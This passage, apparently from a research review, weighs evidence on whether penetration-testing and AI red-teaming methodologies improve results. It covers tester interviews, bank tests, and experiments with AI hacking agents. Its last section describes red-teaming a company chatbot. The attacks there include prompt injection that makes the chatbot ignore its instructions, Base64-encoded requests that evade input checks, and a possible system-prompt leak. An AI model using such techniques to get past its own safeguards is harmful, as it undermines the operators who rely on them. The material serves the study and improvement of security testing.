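A methodology could also be valuable without raising the average, if it made bad results less likely. A client who can afford only one test might reasonably prefer a tester who always makes five findings to one who usually makes two and occasionally makes 30. To show that a methodology makes bad results less likely, researchers would need to give it to one group, leave a similar group without it, and compare how widely results varied within each. None of the penetration-testing studies did that. Large differences between people can remain even under a strict procedure, as they did with the cognitive walkthrough. The closest thing to a success was the language model, which brought the typical tester much nearer to the group's average but still left some testers more than a hundred points apart.

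## What testers and their clients report

Penetration testers usually work for clients, who decide which systems the testers may attack, how long they have and sometimes which attacks they may use. Few experiments reproduce these conditions. Interviews with testers and clients show whether anyone follows a methodology in paid work and what clients get from the tests.

For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), Knowles, Baron and McGarr spoke to 54 people in 46 interviews, mostly in the UK. Thirty-two were "providers", who worked for 22 organisations that sell tests. Fifteen were clients, ranging from tiny businesses to a large financial institution. Nine, including two of the providers, spoke for coordinating bodies such as accreditation schemes. The study was a joint project with the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, which wanted to know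 whether the industry needed new standards. BSI had an interest in the answer, and McGarr worked there.

### Methodologies in paid work

None of the 32 providers followed a single published methodology. They described their in-house methods as mixtures of public ones, and some described the mixture very loosely ("whatever's available"). Sixteen mentioned OWASP, ten the OSSTMM, six PTES and three NIST.

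These figures probably overstate how much the documents guide the work. Most of the 16 named OWASP, which runs many projects, only in general terms. Three of the providers had worked on PTES themselves, so they may account for half of its six mentions. Knowles and colleagues also suspected that some people named a methodology mainly to show that their own had outside influences.

Most providers either did not know about or did not care about OWASP's ASVS, the source of the written tests for OpenMRS. Two had tested against it, but only because clients asked. Another thought that even experienced testers could not meet its requirements in the time clients pay for. One provider who did not use it considered it "good as a sales tool".

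The providers wanted to keep their own methods so they could adapt each test to the client, and they doubted that a written standard could keep up with the technology. But they also competed with one another, and a firm that sells its expertise has little to gain from a standard that makes its service look like everyone else's. We can't tell from the interviews how much each motive mattered.

Most of these firms had assembled their own procedure and could depart from it, so an experiment that compared strict use of PTES with free testing would describe few of them.

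Testers also disagreed about what a penetration test has to prove. Many providers avoided the exploits that count as proof under NIST's scheme. Some would enter a single apostrophe into a form, see a database error and stop. One judged whether an attack was feasible "on the balance of probability". Sometimes a client forbade the exploit but gave the tester a login to the machine, so the test could continue as if the attack had worked. Avoiding exploits is safer for live systems and saves time, but two firms that each report ten flaws may have very different evidence for them.

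### What clients could judge

Clients often could not tell providers apart, even when the providers held official approval. One client said you almost had to be "an expert yourself to buy an expert". Providers complained that clients did not understand what they needed and chose mainly on price. Much of the confusion came from the label "penetration test", which some firms applied to little more than an automated scan. Eighteen providers and five clients supported consistent definitions.

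Some clients had reasons to want fewer findings. UK public bodies needed an approved test before they could join a shared government network, and a poor result could count against them. Several of these clients told Knowles and colleagues that their peers narrowed the scope of tests to reduce the risk of bad results. A methodology cannot help a tester find flaws in systems that the client has excluded from the test.

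Even clients who want thorough tests may leave many of their systems untested. Security Magazine's *Cyber leaders say penetration testing is not foolproof* reports a survey of organisations with at least 3,000 employees. Of these, 70 per cent used penetration tests to measure their security and 69 per cent to prevent breaches, but only 38 per cent tested more than half of their exposed systems each year. CyCognito, the security company that commissioned the survey, had a commercial interest in showing the limits of ordinary testing.

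Clients judge a test mostly by its report, and they disagreed sharply about how good the reports were. One was "very impressed", while another said reports were often just the output of a scanning program saved as a PDF. Smaller clients were generally happier than larger ones, which usually had more technical staff. The smaller clients were probably less able to spot a poor report, though they may instead have hired better testers. Providers were biased too. They were satisfied with their own reports and mostly critical of everyone else's.

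Larger clients particularly wanted to know the root causes of their flaws, but only seven of the 32 providers said they included this analysis. Without it, clients tended to fix only the reported fault and see the same kind of problem again the next year. Only nine providers included a command or script for reproducing a flaw. One provider called leaving these out a "business decision", because a client who cannot check a repair has to pay for a retest.

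Providers also rated severity differently. Some used CVSS, some adapted it, and others used their own scales or rated findings high, medium or low. This made it hard for clients to compare firms or track their own progress from year to year. Most providers opposed a compulsory scale, though some would have accepted having to include the unmodified CVSS score next to their own.

A methodology could fix many of these problems without changing how anyone searches for flaws. In *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, which BSI published in 2015, Knowles, Baron and McGarr called for standard terms for the different kinds of test, guidelines for reports, and guidelines for using test results as evidence in security audits. They did not call for a general standard for the practical testing.

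This does not show that such a standard would be unhelpful, because Knowles and colleagues already knew that the industry was hostile to standardising the technical work and deliberately concentrated on other parts of the job. They did encourage the industry to develop methodologies for specialised targets such as industrial control systems. Providers said that no public methodology existed for these, although a few did exist.

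### How testers choose the next step

For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners about what they do during a test. The interviews averaged 55 minutes each. The participants were mostly from Central Europe, and all had at least four years' experience in IT security.

The testers often said they relied on intuition. When Happe and Cito asked what they meant, they described fairly specific cues. A tester might see that an application accepts file uploads, which are hard to make safe, and test that feature first. Some became hopeful when they saw the programming language PHP. Others looked for mistakes they had once made as programmers, or for a flaw they had read about recently. The testers built an idea of how the system ought to behave, then looked for requests that made it behave differently.

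A methodology can include a step for examining uploads, but it cannot easily give a tester the sense that a particular response looks odd. One tester described "some organ that tingles" when an operation seems suspicious. The testers disagreed about whether people can learn this sense from scratch, but agreed that practice improves it.

They used formal procedure as well, and the amount depended on the work:

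| Kind of test | Typical effort | How testers organised the work |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test of an application | 5–10 days | Free exploration combined with checklists or standards |
| Internal network test | 7–10 days | Phases, from quiet attacks to ones defenders would notice |
| Industrial system test | 7–10 days | Often only scenarios agreed with the client beforehand |
| Red-team exercise | 30 days or more | An objective, with a route that changes as the team learns |

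Every web tester combined exploration with exhaustive checks, in no particular order. Some ran automated checks in the background while they explored by hand. So the experiments on systematic and exploratory testing separated two activities that these testers do together.

Much of the manual work was methodical even without a published standard. The web testers spent the most time on authorisation. A tester gets an account in each user group, then checks whether one account can reach data that belongs to another. This work is repetitive but hard to automate, because only someone who knows the intended rules can tell whether a response is wrong.

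In industrial systems, where a mistake could have catastrophic physical effects, testers and clients often agree on scenarios in a workshop, and the testers then run only those. The main benefit is safety. But the workshop and the testing share a fixed time budget, so more careful planning leaves less time for testing.

The testers described checklists mainly as quality control. They worried about overlooking a flaw that somebody would later exploit, and one said that motivation declined after three or four days on a web application. A checklist, an automated scan or a colleague could catch what a tired tester missed. Most firms built their checklists from OWASP documents and kept them private, and nobody mentioned PTES.

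Happe and Cito also cite a study by Van den Hout that set out to measure how methodologies affect test quality. Van den Hout found that only one of the methodologies reviewed was widely used, and that testers did not follow its recommendations for a structured approach. This makes any study of methodologies in the field difficult, because a firm that names a methodology may not be following it.

For *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people. Some were software testers, who check programs before release, and the others were independent "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws with permission, often for rewards. The two groups described similar processes but seemed to get different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. That fits the large differences between testers in the previous section. But nearly everyone's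 process looks similar when described this broadly, since anyone who hunts for flaws has to learn about the program, explore it and recognise a problem. Two people could describe the same process and still differ greatly in how thoroughly they did each part.

### Why testers cannot report what they missed

Interviews are good evidence of how providers use methodologies. If none of 32 providers says it follows one methodology exactly, strict use is probably rare among similar firms, especially since providers had an incentive to sound methodical. Clients are also the best source on whether they could understand a report or act on it.

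Testers and their clients can't tell from experience whether a methodology finds more flaws. Testers don't know which flaws a test missed, and few ever see the same system tested in another way. For example, a tester who always starts with file uploads and often finds flaws there will trust the habit more each year, even if the login pages contain twice as many. Happe and Cito warn that their interviewees may find flaws where they look and ignore plentiful ones elsewhere.

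A tester who credits a checklist has the same problem. The tester can point to a flaw that the checklist helped find, but does not know what they would have found by exploring freely for the same amount of time. Clients know even less. A later breach might reveal a flaw that the test missed, but many flaws never lead to a breach, and a breach may come through a system outside the test's scope.

### Accreditation schemes

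The UK has two well-known schemes for approving testing firms. CHECK is a government scheme for firms that test public bodies. CESG, the information-security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran it at the time of the interviews. CREST is a not-for-profit industry body. Ten of the providers Knowles and colleagues interviewed worked for CHECK firms and 18 for CREST members, with some overlap.

Both schemes required a firm to have a documented methodology and reviewed it before approving the firm. CREST also looked at how the firm protected information, ran its operations and trained its staff. Its qualifications for individuals assumed roughly 6,000 hours of practice for a Registered Tester and 10,000 for a Certified one. Most interviewees thought the schemes had made the industry more professional.

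The schemes' checks on finished work were more limited. CESG reviewed CHECK reports for quality and raised any problems with the firm or its customer. Once a year, it also asked each firm for two examples of work that best showed the firm's technical ability. A firm's best work is weak evidence of the quality of its ordinary work, though CESG's wider review of reports would have helped it judge that. CREST did not audit reports at the time. Two providers thought it should, but client confidentiality would have made that difficult.

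A reviewer can notice a vague explanation or an unsupported claim in a report, but not a flaw that the tester overlooked, unless somebody tests the system again. Accreditation may well select better testers, but it would not show whether their methodology or their experience made them better.

### Regulator-led tests of banks

Regulators can compare results across many organisations. In the UK's CBEST programme, accredited firms attack the live systems of important financial institutions. Threat-intelligence specialists first choose plausible attackers and scenarios for each institution, and the testers then act them out. The programme reached its tenth year in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). Until 2023, only the participating firms saw the results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023).

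The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests, in which testers recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. They exploited unpatched machines, weak passwords, credentials saved in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. Most of these weaknesses were familiar. In American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the regulators say their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences.

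CBEST produces findings that regulators consider useful. But every institution in the programme uses the same framework, so there is no group of similar banks tested without it to compare them with. It is also hard to tell why basic weaknesses feature so prominently in the findings. Banks may be neglecting the basics, or testers may be taking the easiest way in, as red teams normally do.

The regulators strongly encourage institutions to change testing firms between CBEST exercises, partly because a new firm brings different methods and techniques, and they will question institutions that do not. Changing firms is a sensible remedy for shared blind spots because it varies how testers search, even though CBEST fixes how they select scenarios. The Bank of England gives no figures for how much a new firm finds that the previous one missed, so the advice rests on judgement. The regulators may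 be able to check it by comparing successive tests, although a bank's systems will have changed between them.

### Breach and insurance data

In 2016, Knowles and colleagues found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing is in practice. Researchers have since measured what different people find on the same target, as in the OpenMRS study and the trial with ten professionals on a university network. But no published study appears to have compared the number of breaches at firms tested under different methodologies.

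Field research on other security measures has gone further. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents, eleven from industry and seven from universities. The two measures that consistently performed best were reducing the "attack surface", meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, and, in second place, installing security updates quickly. In one study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim.

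A penetration test may identify ports to close and missing updates, but the client has to act on the report. Even an excellent methodology could therefore have no visible effect on breaches if clients ignore the findings, and a mediocre one could look effective because its clients fix everything reported.

A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. Yet when Marsh compared whole organisations, it was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the eleven measures tested. One explanation in the review is that organisations apply it inconsistently. Similarly, a survey that asked only whether a firm's testers "use a methodology" would not show how consistently they apply it, and nearly every provider in the UK interviews could have said yes.

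Careful firms also tend to do many things well. In another of the reviewed studies, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. A second login step doesn't restore locked files, so the difference is probably because firms that use one are better prepared in general. Firms that insist on a rigorous testing methodology may likewise have fewer breaches because they also have better backups and install updates faster.

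The bias can also run the other way. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues point out that firms that spend more on security often report more attacks, because many firms invest only after a breach. To correct for this, they analyzed a survey of Israeli firms using an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect a firm's incidents only by changing how many precautions it takes. Theirs came from questions about a cybersecurity directive. The working-paper version reports that, after this correction, firms that adopted more security controls had fewer incidents.

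Researchers could study testing methodologies in a similar way if a regulator required some firms to adopt one and did not require it of comparable firms. The PCI DSS requirement for a documented methodology is poorly suited to such a study, because an organisation can meet it by writing down what its testers already do.

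## Experiments that give AI testing agents a fixed procedure

Firms that use different methodologies also have different staff, clients and systems, so it is hard to tell how much the methodology affects their results. This is much less of a problem with AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Researchers can run the same agent on identical copies of a target, with and without a written procedure, as often as they can afford, as Erdem did with 100 runs per model. This wouldn't work with a human tester, who would remember the first attempt.

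An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. If an agent solves 80 per cent of its tasks with a procedure and 60 per cent without it, and nothing else changed, the procedure added 20 percentage points.

There appears to be no published ablation of PTES or OWASP's testing guide. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for AI testers with stages based on PTES, found that PTES guides people well but does not define its phases finely enough for automation. This is likely one reason researchers have tested other procedures instead.

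### A task tree from a catalogue of attacks

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) arranges 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, in a fixed tree. Each technique has a description, a status, a space for findings and a list of techniques that may follow it. The model chooses the next technique from that list and writes the commands, which a person runs. The model cannot use any technique outside the tree.

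The comparison system was PentestGPT, in which the model writes its own task tree and revises it as it goes. Three models used both systems on ten practice machines from the training site HackTheBox. The machines had 103 subtasks in total.

| Model | Subtasks completed with its own tree | Subtasks completed with the fixed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
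| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The fixed tree made the two weaker models almost as good as GPT-4. GPT-4 itself gained only three subtasks, which could easily be luck with one reported result per machine. It did need fewer queries, though. Summed across the machines, it used 530 with the fixed tree and 1,334 without it, and the prompts were about the same length.

The weaker models' gains are too large to dismiss, but the attack techniques in the tree may not have caused them. When Llama-3-8B had to maintain its own tree, it made no progress after the sixth query on six of the ten machines. Gemini-1.5 kept requesting a scan whose results it already had. In the fixed-tree system, ordinary program code stores the tree and records which tasks are finished, so the model is less likely to lose track of what has been done. Nakano and colleagues therefore changed both the procedure and the record-keeping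 at the same time.

### Procedure or memory

An older experiment, *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), tested guidance and memory separately on 12 Linux machines, each with one flaw. Agents started with an ordinary user account and had up to 60 commands to gain full control of a machine. In some runs, the agent received a hint about the kind of flaw, such as that the administrator might be reusing a password. The hints imitated items on a tester's checklist. In other runs, the model kept a running summary of what it had learned instead of the full log of commands.

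GPT-4-Turbo took control of four machines with neither aid, eight with the hints, eight with the summary and ten with both, so better memory alone helped as much as the hints. The cost per machine solved fell from $5.45 to $1.54 with the summary and to $0.79 with both aids. These figures come from one reported attempt per machine in each condition.

The hints were also much better than a real checklist, because each one pointed to the flaw that was actually there, while a tester with a checklist also has to work through irrelevant items. Happe and colleagues also tested something closer to a real procedure, in which the agent ran a standard scanning script, chose three lines of attack and tried up to 20 commands for each. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's total only from four machines to five.

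In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a more capable successor to PentestGPT and measured its performance as they added each component. They used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and ran three trials on three sets of targets: 104 web puzzles, 13 practice machines and a simulated company network of five computers.

| Components | Web puzzles solved | Practice machines taken over | Network computers taken over |
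|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a command line | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Tools and playbooks added | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Planner added | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The full system's median cost was $0.18 for a web puzzle, $4.20 for a practice machine and $28.50 for the network.

The playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for common attacks, are the closest thing here to a written methodology. But Deng and colleagues added them together with interfaces for 38 security tools, so their separate effect is unknown. Even combined, the playbooks and interfaces did not improve results on the network, where an agent has to connect many steps. Memory did help there. It was a database, kept outside the model's conversation, of the computers, passwords and flaws found so far. Because the researchers added memory last, the result shows only how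 much it helped an agent that already had the other components.

The planner estimates how difficult each line of attack is and abandons those that keep failing. This can keep the system from getting stuck on one approach. On one machine, the original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never switched to another approach, while the new system stopped trying to crack it and found a way around the login. But the same rule can also make the system abandon the right approach too early. The one practice machine the new system failed to take over required an attack on an undocumented protocol, which the planner abandoned after three failures.

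### Manuals for a more capable model

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of written procedures. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 15 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to recover hidden text. The model had the same tools in every run but received one of four sets of documents. It tried each puzzle three times with each set, for a total of 180 runs of up to an hour each.

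| Documents | Length in tokens | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier sessions added | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Step-by-step protocol and attack templates added instead | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| All of these, plus guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The model's success rate rose with the amount of documentation, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). It solved nine of the puzzles every time, whichever documents it had. On the other six, its success rate rose from 44 per cent with the shortest documents to 67 per cent with the full set, but with so few runs that difference is not significant either. Much of the overall gain came from one puzzle that the model solved only with the full set. Without that puzzle, the totals are 35 of 42 with the tool descriptions and 36 of 42 with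 the full set.

More documentation sometimes seemed to hurt. On one cryptography puzzle, the model succeeded three times out of three with only the tool descriptions, but once with the full documentation. The operator noted that with the most documentation, the agent occasionally "forgets things and ignores instructions". But on a puzzle that required measuring how long a program took to respond, the model succeeded only when it had the attack templates. Without them, it chose a method that could not work. Success depended on having a particular piece of knowledge, as it did for the people who missed the MD5 flaw in the code-review experiment.

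Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, analysed the same runs and estimated the gain from the full set at between −7 and +25 percentage points. They contrasted this with *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of 84 tasks from many fields, where written instructions raised success by an average of 16 points, although they lowered it on 16 tasks. On one intrusion-detection task, success rose from zero to 81.5 per cent.

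Chacko and colleagues suggest that procedures help less when the tools give fast, clear feedback. An agent that sees an attack fail within seconds can correct itself without a procedure. This is plausible, but they did not vary the feedback, and many of the puzzles may have been too easy for a procedure to help.

### Weaker and stronger models

In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, the fixed tree added more than 55 percentage points for each of the weaker models and three for GPT-4. *SecRespond* (2026) reports a similar pattern in defensive work. Agents investigating a break-in received instructions on how to investigate but no facts about the case. The models that had planned worst gained most, though the instructions did not guarantee an improvement.

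But a model can also be too weak to use guidance, because a hint about where to look is of little use if the model cannot carry out the attack. With the hints from Happe and colleagues, Llama-3-8B went from zero machines to two and Llama-3-70B from three to four, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each gained four.

Deng and colleagues argue that an agent's design matters less as models improve. Across five older systems, the share of web puzzles solved ranged from 27 to 39 per cent with GPT-4o and from 40 to 49 per cent with GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 12 percentage points to nine. Deng and colleagues describe it as shrinking by about half because they measure it relative to the lowest score.

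*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) provides better evidence from the same 104 puzzles. It tested Codex, a general coding agent not specialized for security work, running GPT-5. With its standard prompt, Codex solved 70 puzzles on each of two passes. With a detailed security prompt it solved 64 and 58, and with another security prompt it solved 60 and 68. Each pass cost about $28 with the standard prompt and $32 to $33 with the security prompts. There was no sign that the extra instructions helped, though some of the difference may be chance, since 22 puzzles were solved in only one of the two standard-prompt passes. Neither security prompt was a published methodology.

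Newer models made a much larger difference. With the standard prompt, Codex averaged 67.3 per cent with GPT-5, 79.8 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 92.3 per cent with GPT-5.5. In the ablation by Deng and colleagues, their system rose from 54 to 85 per cent with GPT-5.2, but Codex reached almost 80 per cent with the same model and none of their components. Most of the 31-point gain therefore seems to reflect a weak starting point. The comparison is rough, because Dhakal and colleagues repaired about 40 of the puzzles and did not rerun Deng and colleagues' system, which also appears to have cost less per puzzle.

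*Cochise* (2026), which presents another testing agent, describes the same trend in the field, with simpler systems replacing complex ones as models improved. It adds that structure still helps smaller models, which some organisations prefer because they can run them privately. The shrinking gains may also be partly an artefact of the tests, because a model that solves 92 per cent of the puzzles without a procedure has little room to improve with one.

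### Puzzles and open-ended targets

Most of these experiments end when the agent reaches a set goal. This makes success easy to score but doesn't measure coverage, which is one of the main things a checklist is supposed to improve. An agent that tries the right attack first gets a full score even if it ignores the rest of the system. The experiments also give agents unusually good feedback. In an ordinary penetration test, testers get no error message about a page they never opened, so procedures could be more useful there if Chacko and colleagues are right about feedback.

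*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes a better test, in which agents must report every valid flaw they find in three applications. Security researchers had listed 108 flaws in these applications, so the test can measure the agents' recall. But the experiment compares three complete systems, not the same system with and without a procedure.

Tests on larger networks have the same limitation. On the university network, ARTEMIS did better than the more rigid Incalmo, but the two systems differed in many other ways. Yu and colleagues' autonomous run reached no internal machines, but there was no matching run with a procedure. Deng and colleagues entered their full system in a live contest with 13 new machines, and it compromised ten of them. The machines had no published solutions, so the system was unlikely to be relying on memorised answers, but they did not enter a version without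 the planner or playbooks.

### What agents can show about human experts

Happe and colleagues also tested one professional with seven years of experience, who had about five minutes for each machine. The professional solved nine of the 12, then tried the other three again with the hints and solved two of them. The hints, the second attempt, or both may have helped.

Agents and people also need help with different things. Agents often lose track of passwords and other facts they found earlier, which a human tester can write down. People get tired and bored, which is partly why the testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed valued checklists. An experiment on agents would not measure that benefit. A capable model's training data probably also included a great deal about public methodologies, so comparing runs with and without a procedure may only measure the effect of reminding the model of what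 it already learned.

A hundred runs of one model can't replace a hundred testers, because they show how much that model varies, not whether a methodology would narrow the gap in results between weak and strong professionals. Agents are more useful for testing the parts of a procedure separately, such as its checks, order of work and record-keeping, and they could serve as a cheap pilot before a trial with people.

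## AI red-teaming frameworks and the evidence their authors offer

Since 2024, government institutes, regulators, industry groups and academics have published many frameworks for AI red teaming, several of which borrow from penetration-testing standards. Their authors support them with expert judgement, worked examples and accounts of past exercises, but none appears to have compared a framework with another way of working.

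The frameworks respond to confusion about AI red teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) noted that it was central to policy discussions and company messaging, yet significant questions remained about what the term meant, what role it could play in regulation and how it related to older kinds of red teaming. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) still found no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria.

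### Frameworks, taxonomies, tools and benchmarks

Process frameworks are easily confused with attack taxonomies, tools and benchmarks. An attack taxonomy, such as OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, catalogues ways to make AI systems fail. A tool sends attacks or helps people write them, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. One document may combine several of these. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), for example, is a process framework that also describes common attacks and lists eight tools.

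Tools are much easier to test than frameworks, because researchers can run two tools on the same model and count the results. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes one such comparison, in which ASTRAL, a program that generates its own test prompts, exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of prompts. This is evidence for ASTRAL but not for any framework, because a team could use ASTRAL with any framework or without one.

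Srivastava and colleagues also warn against comparing applications by attack success rate alone. If a team tests a bank's chatbot with prompts unrelated to banking, the rate may be a poor measure of how safe the chatbot is in use. A framework that requires teams to study the application first could prevent this mistake, although nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

### What the frameworks prescribe

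OWASP has published more AI red-teaming guidance than most organisations. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure around it and its runtime behaviour. In the announcement, OWASP (2025) called this "a structured, risk-based methodology". OWASP has since added a manual with eight phases, which it describes as "practical guidance". It also says its red-teaming initiative will use real-world testing to develop a "standardized methodology for AI Red Teaming". Such testing could produce useful evidence if OWASP published the results alongside those of teams that used other methods.

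The main document for AI agents is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends it as "the primary methodology" for simulated attacks on agents. The recommendation isn't independent, because the AI Exchange produced the guide jointly with the Alliance.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, took part in real red-teaming exercises before writing *Red teaming for Gen AI harms*. The paper describes four main phases and ten good practices, but says there is "not a single, formulaic approach". Its case study of the resources an exercise might need could help a company plan its budget, but is not evidence that the four phases help a team find more problems.

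Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws on the most experience. Srivastava and colleagues summarise some of its eight lessons: automation increases coverage, human oversight remains essential, and red teaming is fundamentally different from benchmarking. A team that has tested 100 products has a good idea of which problems recur. However, as with the CBEST tests of British banks, there is no comparison group of similar products tested in another way.

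The two most ambitious proposals go well beyond testing a model. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams involved from the first idea for a product until its retirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies that cover their security and decision-making as well as their models.

| Framework or proposal | Date or version | What it prescribes | Strongest evidence offered |
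|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute guide | Version 1.10, March 2025 | 15 steps, from approval to follow-up | Worked example on one chatbot |
| OWASP guide | January 2025 | Tests in four areas | Expert judgement |
| OWASP manual | Version 1.0 | Eight phases | Expert judgement |
| Cloud Security Alliance guide | May 2025 | Simulated attacks on AI agents | Expert judgement |
| OWASP AI Exchange guidance | Online guidance | Minimum coverage, with gaps reported | Expert judgement |
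| Ofcom paper | 2024 | Four phases and ten good practices | Observation of exercises and one case study |
| Microsoft's lessons | 2025 | Eight lessons from practice | Case series of 100 products |
| Majumdar and colleagues | 2025 | Seven stages of a system's life, plus model tests | Argument and experience from cybersecurity |
| Brundage and colleagues | January 2026 | Company-wide audits with four levels of assurance | Expert judgement and precedents from other industries |

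Expert judgement may well be right, especially about safety and logistics, where mistakes are easy to notice. It is much less reliable about whether a procedure helps testers find more flaws, because red teamers, like penetration testers, rarely learn which flaws they missed.

### The Japanese guide, step by step

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, is unusual in having published a detailed record of a team following its red-teaming guide. The institute released the first version of the guide in September 2024 and the current one, 1.10, in March 2025. According to the institute's summary, the guide draws on Japan's AI guidelines for business and a survey of other publications and tools. One source was the NIST guide to security testing, which does not list finding more flaws among the benefits of a methodology.

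As part of revising its red-teaming guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute tried the guide on a chatbot that employees used to find internal information for security work. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searched a collection of documents and passed the relevant text to a language model along with the user's question. The final report on the trial, a supplement to the guide's Japanese edition, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), lists 17 people, identified by letters, and a timetable spanning four months. Five of the 17 planned and carried out the attacks.

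Steps 1 to 5 are preparation. Managers approve a proposal, then assign a budget and staff, hiring outside attackers if they lack their own. The red team studies the system and its defences and writes a plan. It sets up accounts and warns the people who run the system, because the attacks may set off alarms. Everyone agrees whom to contact if something breaks or a serious flaw turns up.

In step 6, the team and other staff write risk scenarios, each describing a possible attack and the harm it could do. They first decide how much the system needs each of ten qualities. In the trial, they rated security as a high priority and fairness as a low one, because only employees used the chatbot and its answers did not go directly to customers. They gave each scenario one to three points for how feasible the attack was and one to three for its impact. The staff wrote seven scenarios and dropped one,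 about users reading documents they had no right to see, because the system did not manage access rights.

Step 7 turns each risk scenario into specific attack scenarios. The trial had three for each risk, usually one aimed at the checks on a user's input, one at the model and one at the filters on its output. For the risk of leaked secrets, for instance, the first was to encode a request in Base64 so that the input checks would not recognise it.

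The attacks take place in step 8. The team first used automated tools to send about 10,000 prepared prompts to the language model alone. It then wrote step-by-step attack procedures for the whole chatbot and carried them out, changing them when the responses suggested a better attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute's annex to the guide says "there is no fixed procedure" for adapting the prepared prompts. Like the OSSTMM, the guide therefore leaves much of the search for vulnerabilities to the tester's skill.

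The team keeps records in step 9, including every manual prompt and screenshots of successful attacks. In step 10, it asks staff to delete the temporary accounts and restore any defences they had relaxed.

The last five steps concern reports and repairs. The attackers analyse their results and write a factual report, which other staff check for errors. The system's managers then write a second report on how the flaws could affect the business. They agree on a repair plan and later check that the repairs worked, with another round of red teaming if necessary.

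### A hundred attack procedures and three flaws

In the trial, the team ran 100 attack procedures on the whole chatbot. Seven succeeded or possibly succeeded:

| Origin of the procedure | Procedures run | Successes or possible successes |
|---|---|---|
| Written beforehand | 61 | 4 |
| Written beforehand, then modified | 12 | 1 |
| Added during testing | 27 | 2 |

The success rate was 6.6 per cent for the unmodified procedures and 7.7 per cent for the other 39, far too small a difference to mean anything. The distinct flaws are more informative. The institute grouped the seven results into three:

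- **Prompt injection.** A user could get the chatbot to ignore its instructions. One prewritten procedure, one modified procedure and one new procedure revealed this.
- **Poor filtering of confidential documents.** Three prewritten procedures revealed this.
- **Possible leak of the system prompt**, the hidden instructions that control the chatbot. Only a new procedure revealed this.

The team's prewritten procedures missed the possible leak, and its modified and new ones missed the confidential documents. In the OpenMRS study, too, written tests and free exploration each missed flaws that the other found. But the trial found only three flaws, and the possible leak was the least serious. The people who added new procedures also had no reason to look for flaws that the written ones had already found, so we can't tell from the trial what they would have found without a script.

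The trial came close to measuring recall. Before the attacks, the team planted two documents in the chatbot's collection: a confidential one that should not have been there and a "poisoned" one containing bad data. The confidential document made the second flaw possible, so that flaw partly reflects conditions the team created. None of the three flaws involved the poisoned document. The chatbot may have resisted attacks that relied on it, or the team may not have found one that worked. The institute planted the documents so that attacks could succeed and did not use them to score the team. It does not report whether the attackers knew about them.

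The trial provides little evidence about precision either. The institute says the team did not always prove that an attack had worked, since the aim was to find possible weaknesses and help fix them. The institute does not claim that the team's procedures or coverage were sufficient, or rule out other flaws.

The severity scores also depended heavily on judgement. The team gave the main risks from prompt injection three points for impact and one for feasibility. A total of four means the company can wait to fix the problem until it next replaces the system. With one more point for feasibility, it would have had to fix the current system. One of the successful attacks simply told the chatbot to ignore its usual output format and repeat a given sentence, so another team might well have rated it as more feasible. However, only employees could use the chatbot, which is a reason to give a low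 feasibility score.

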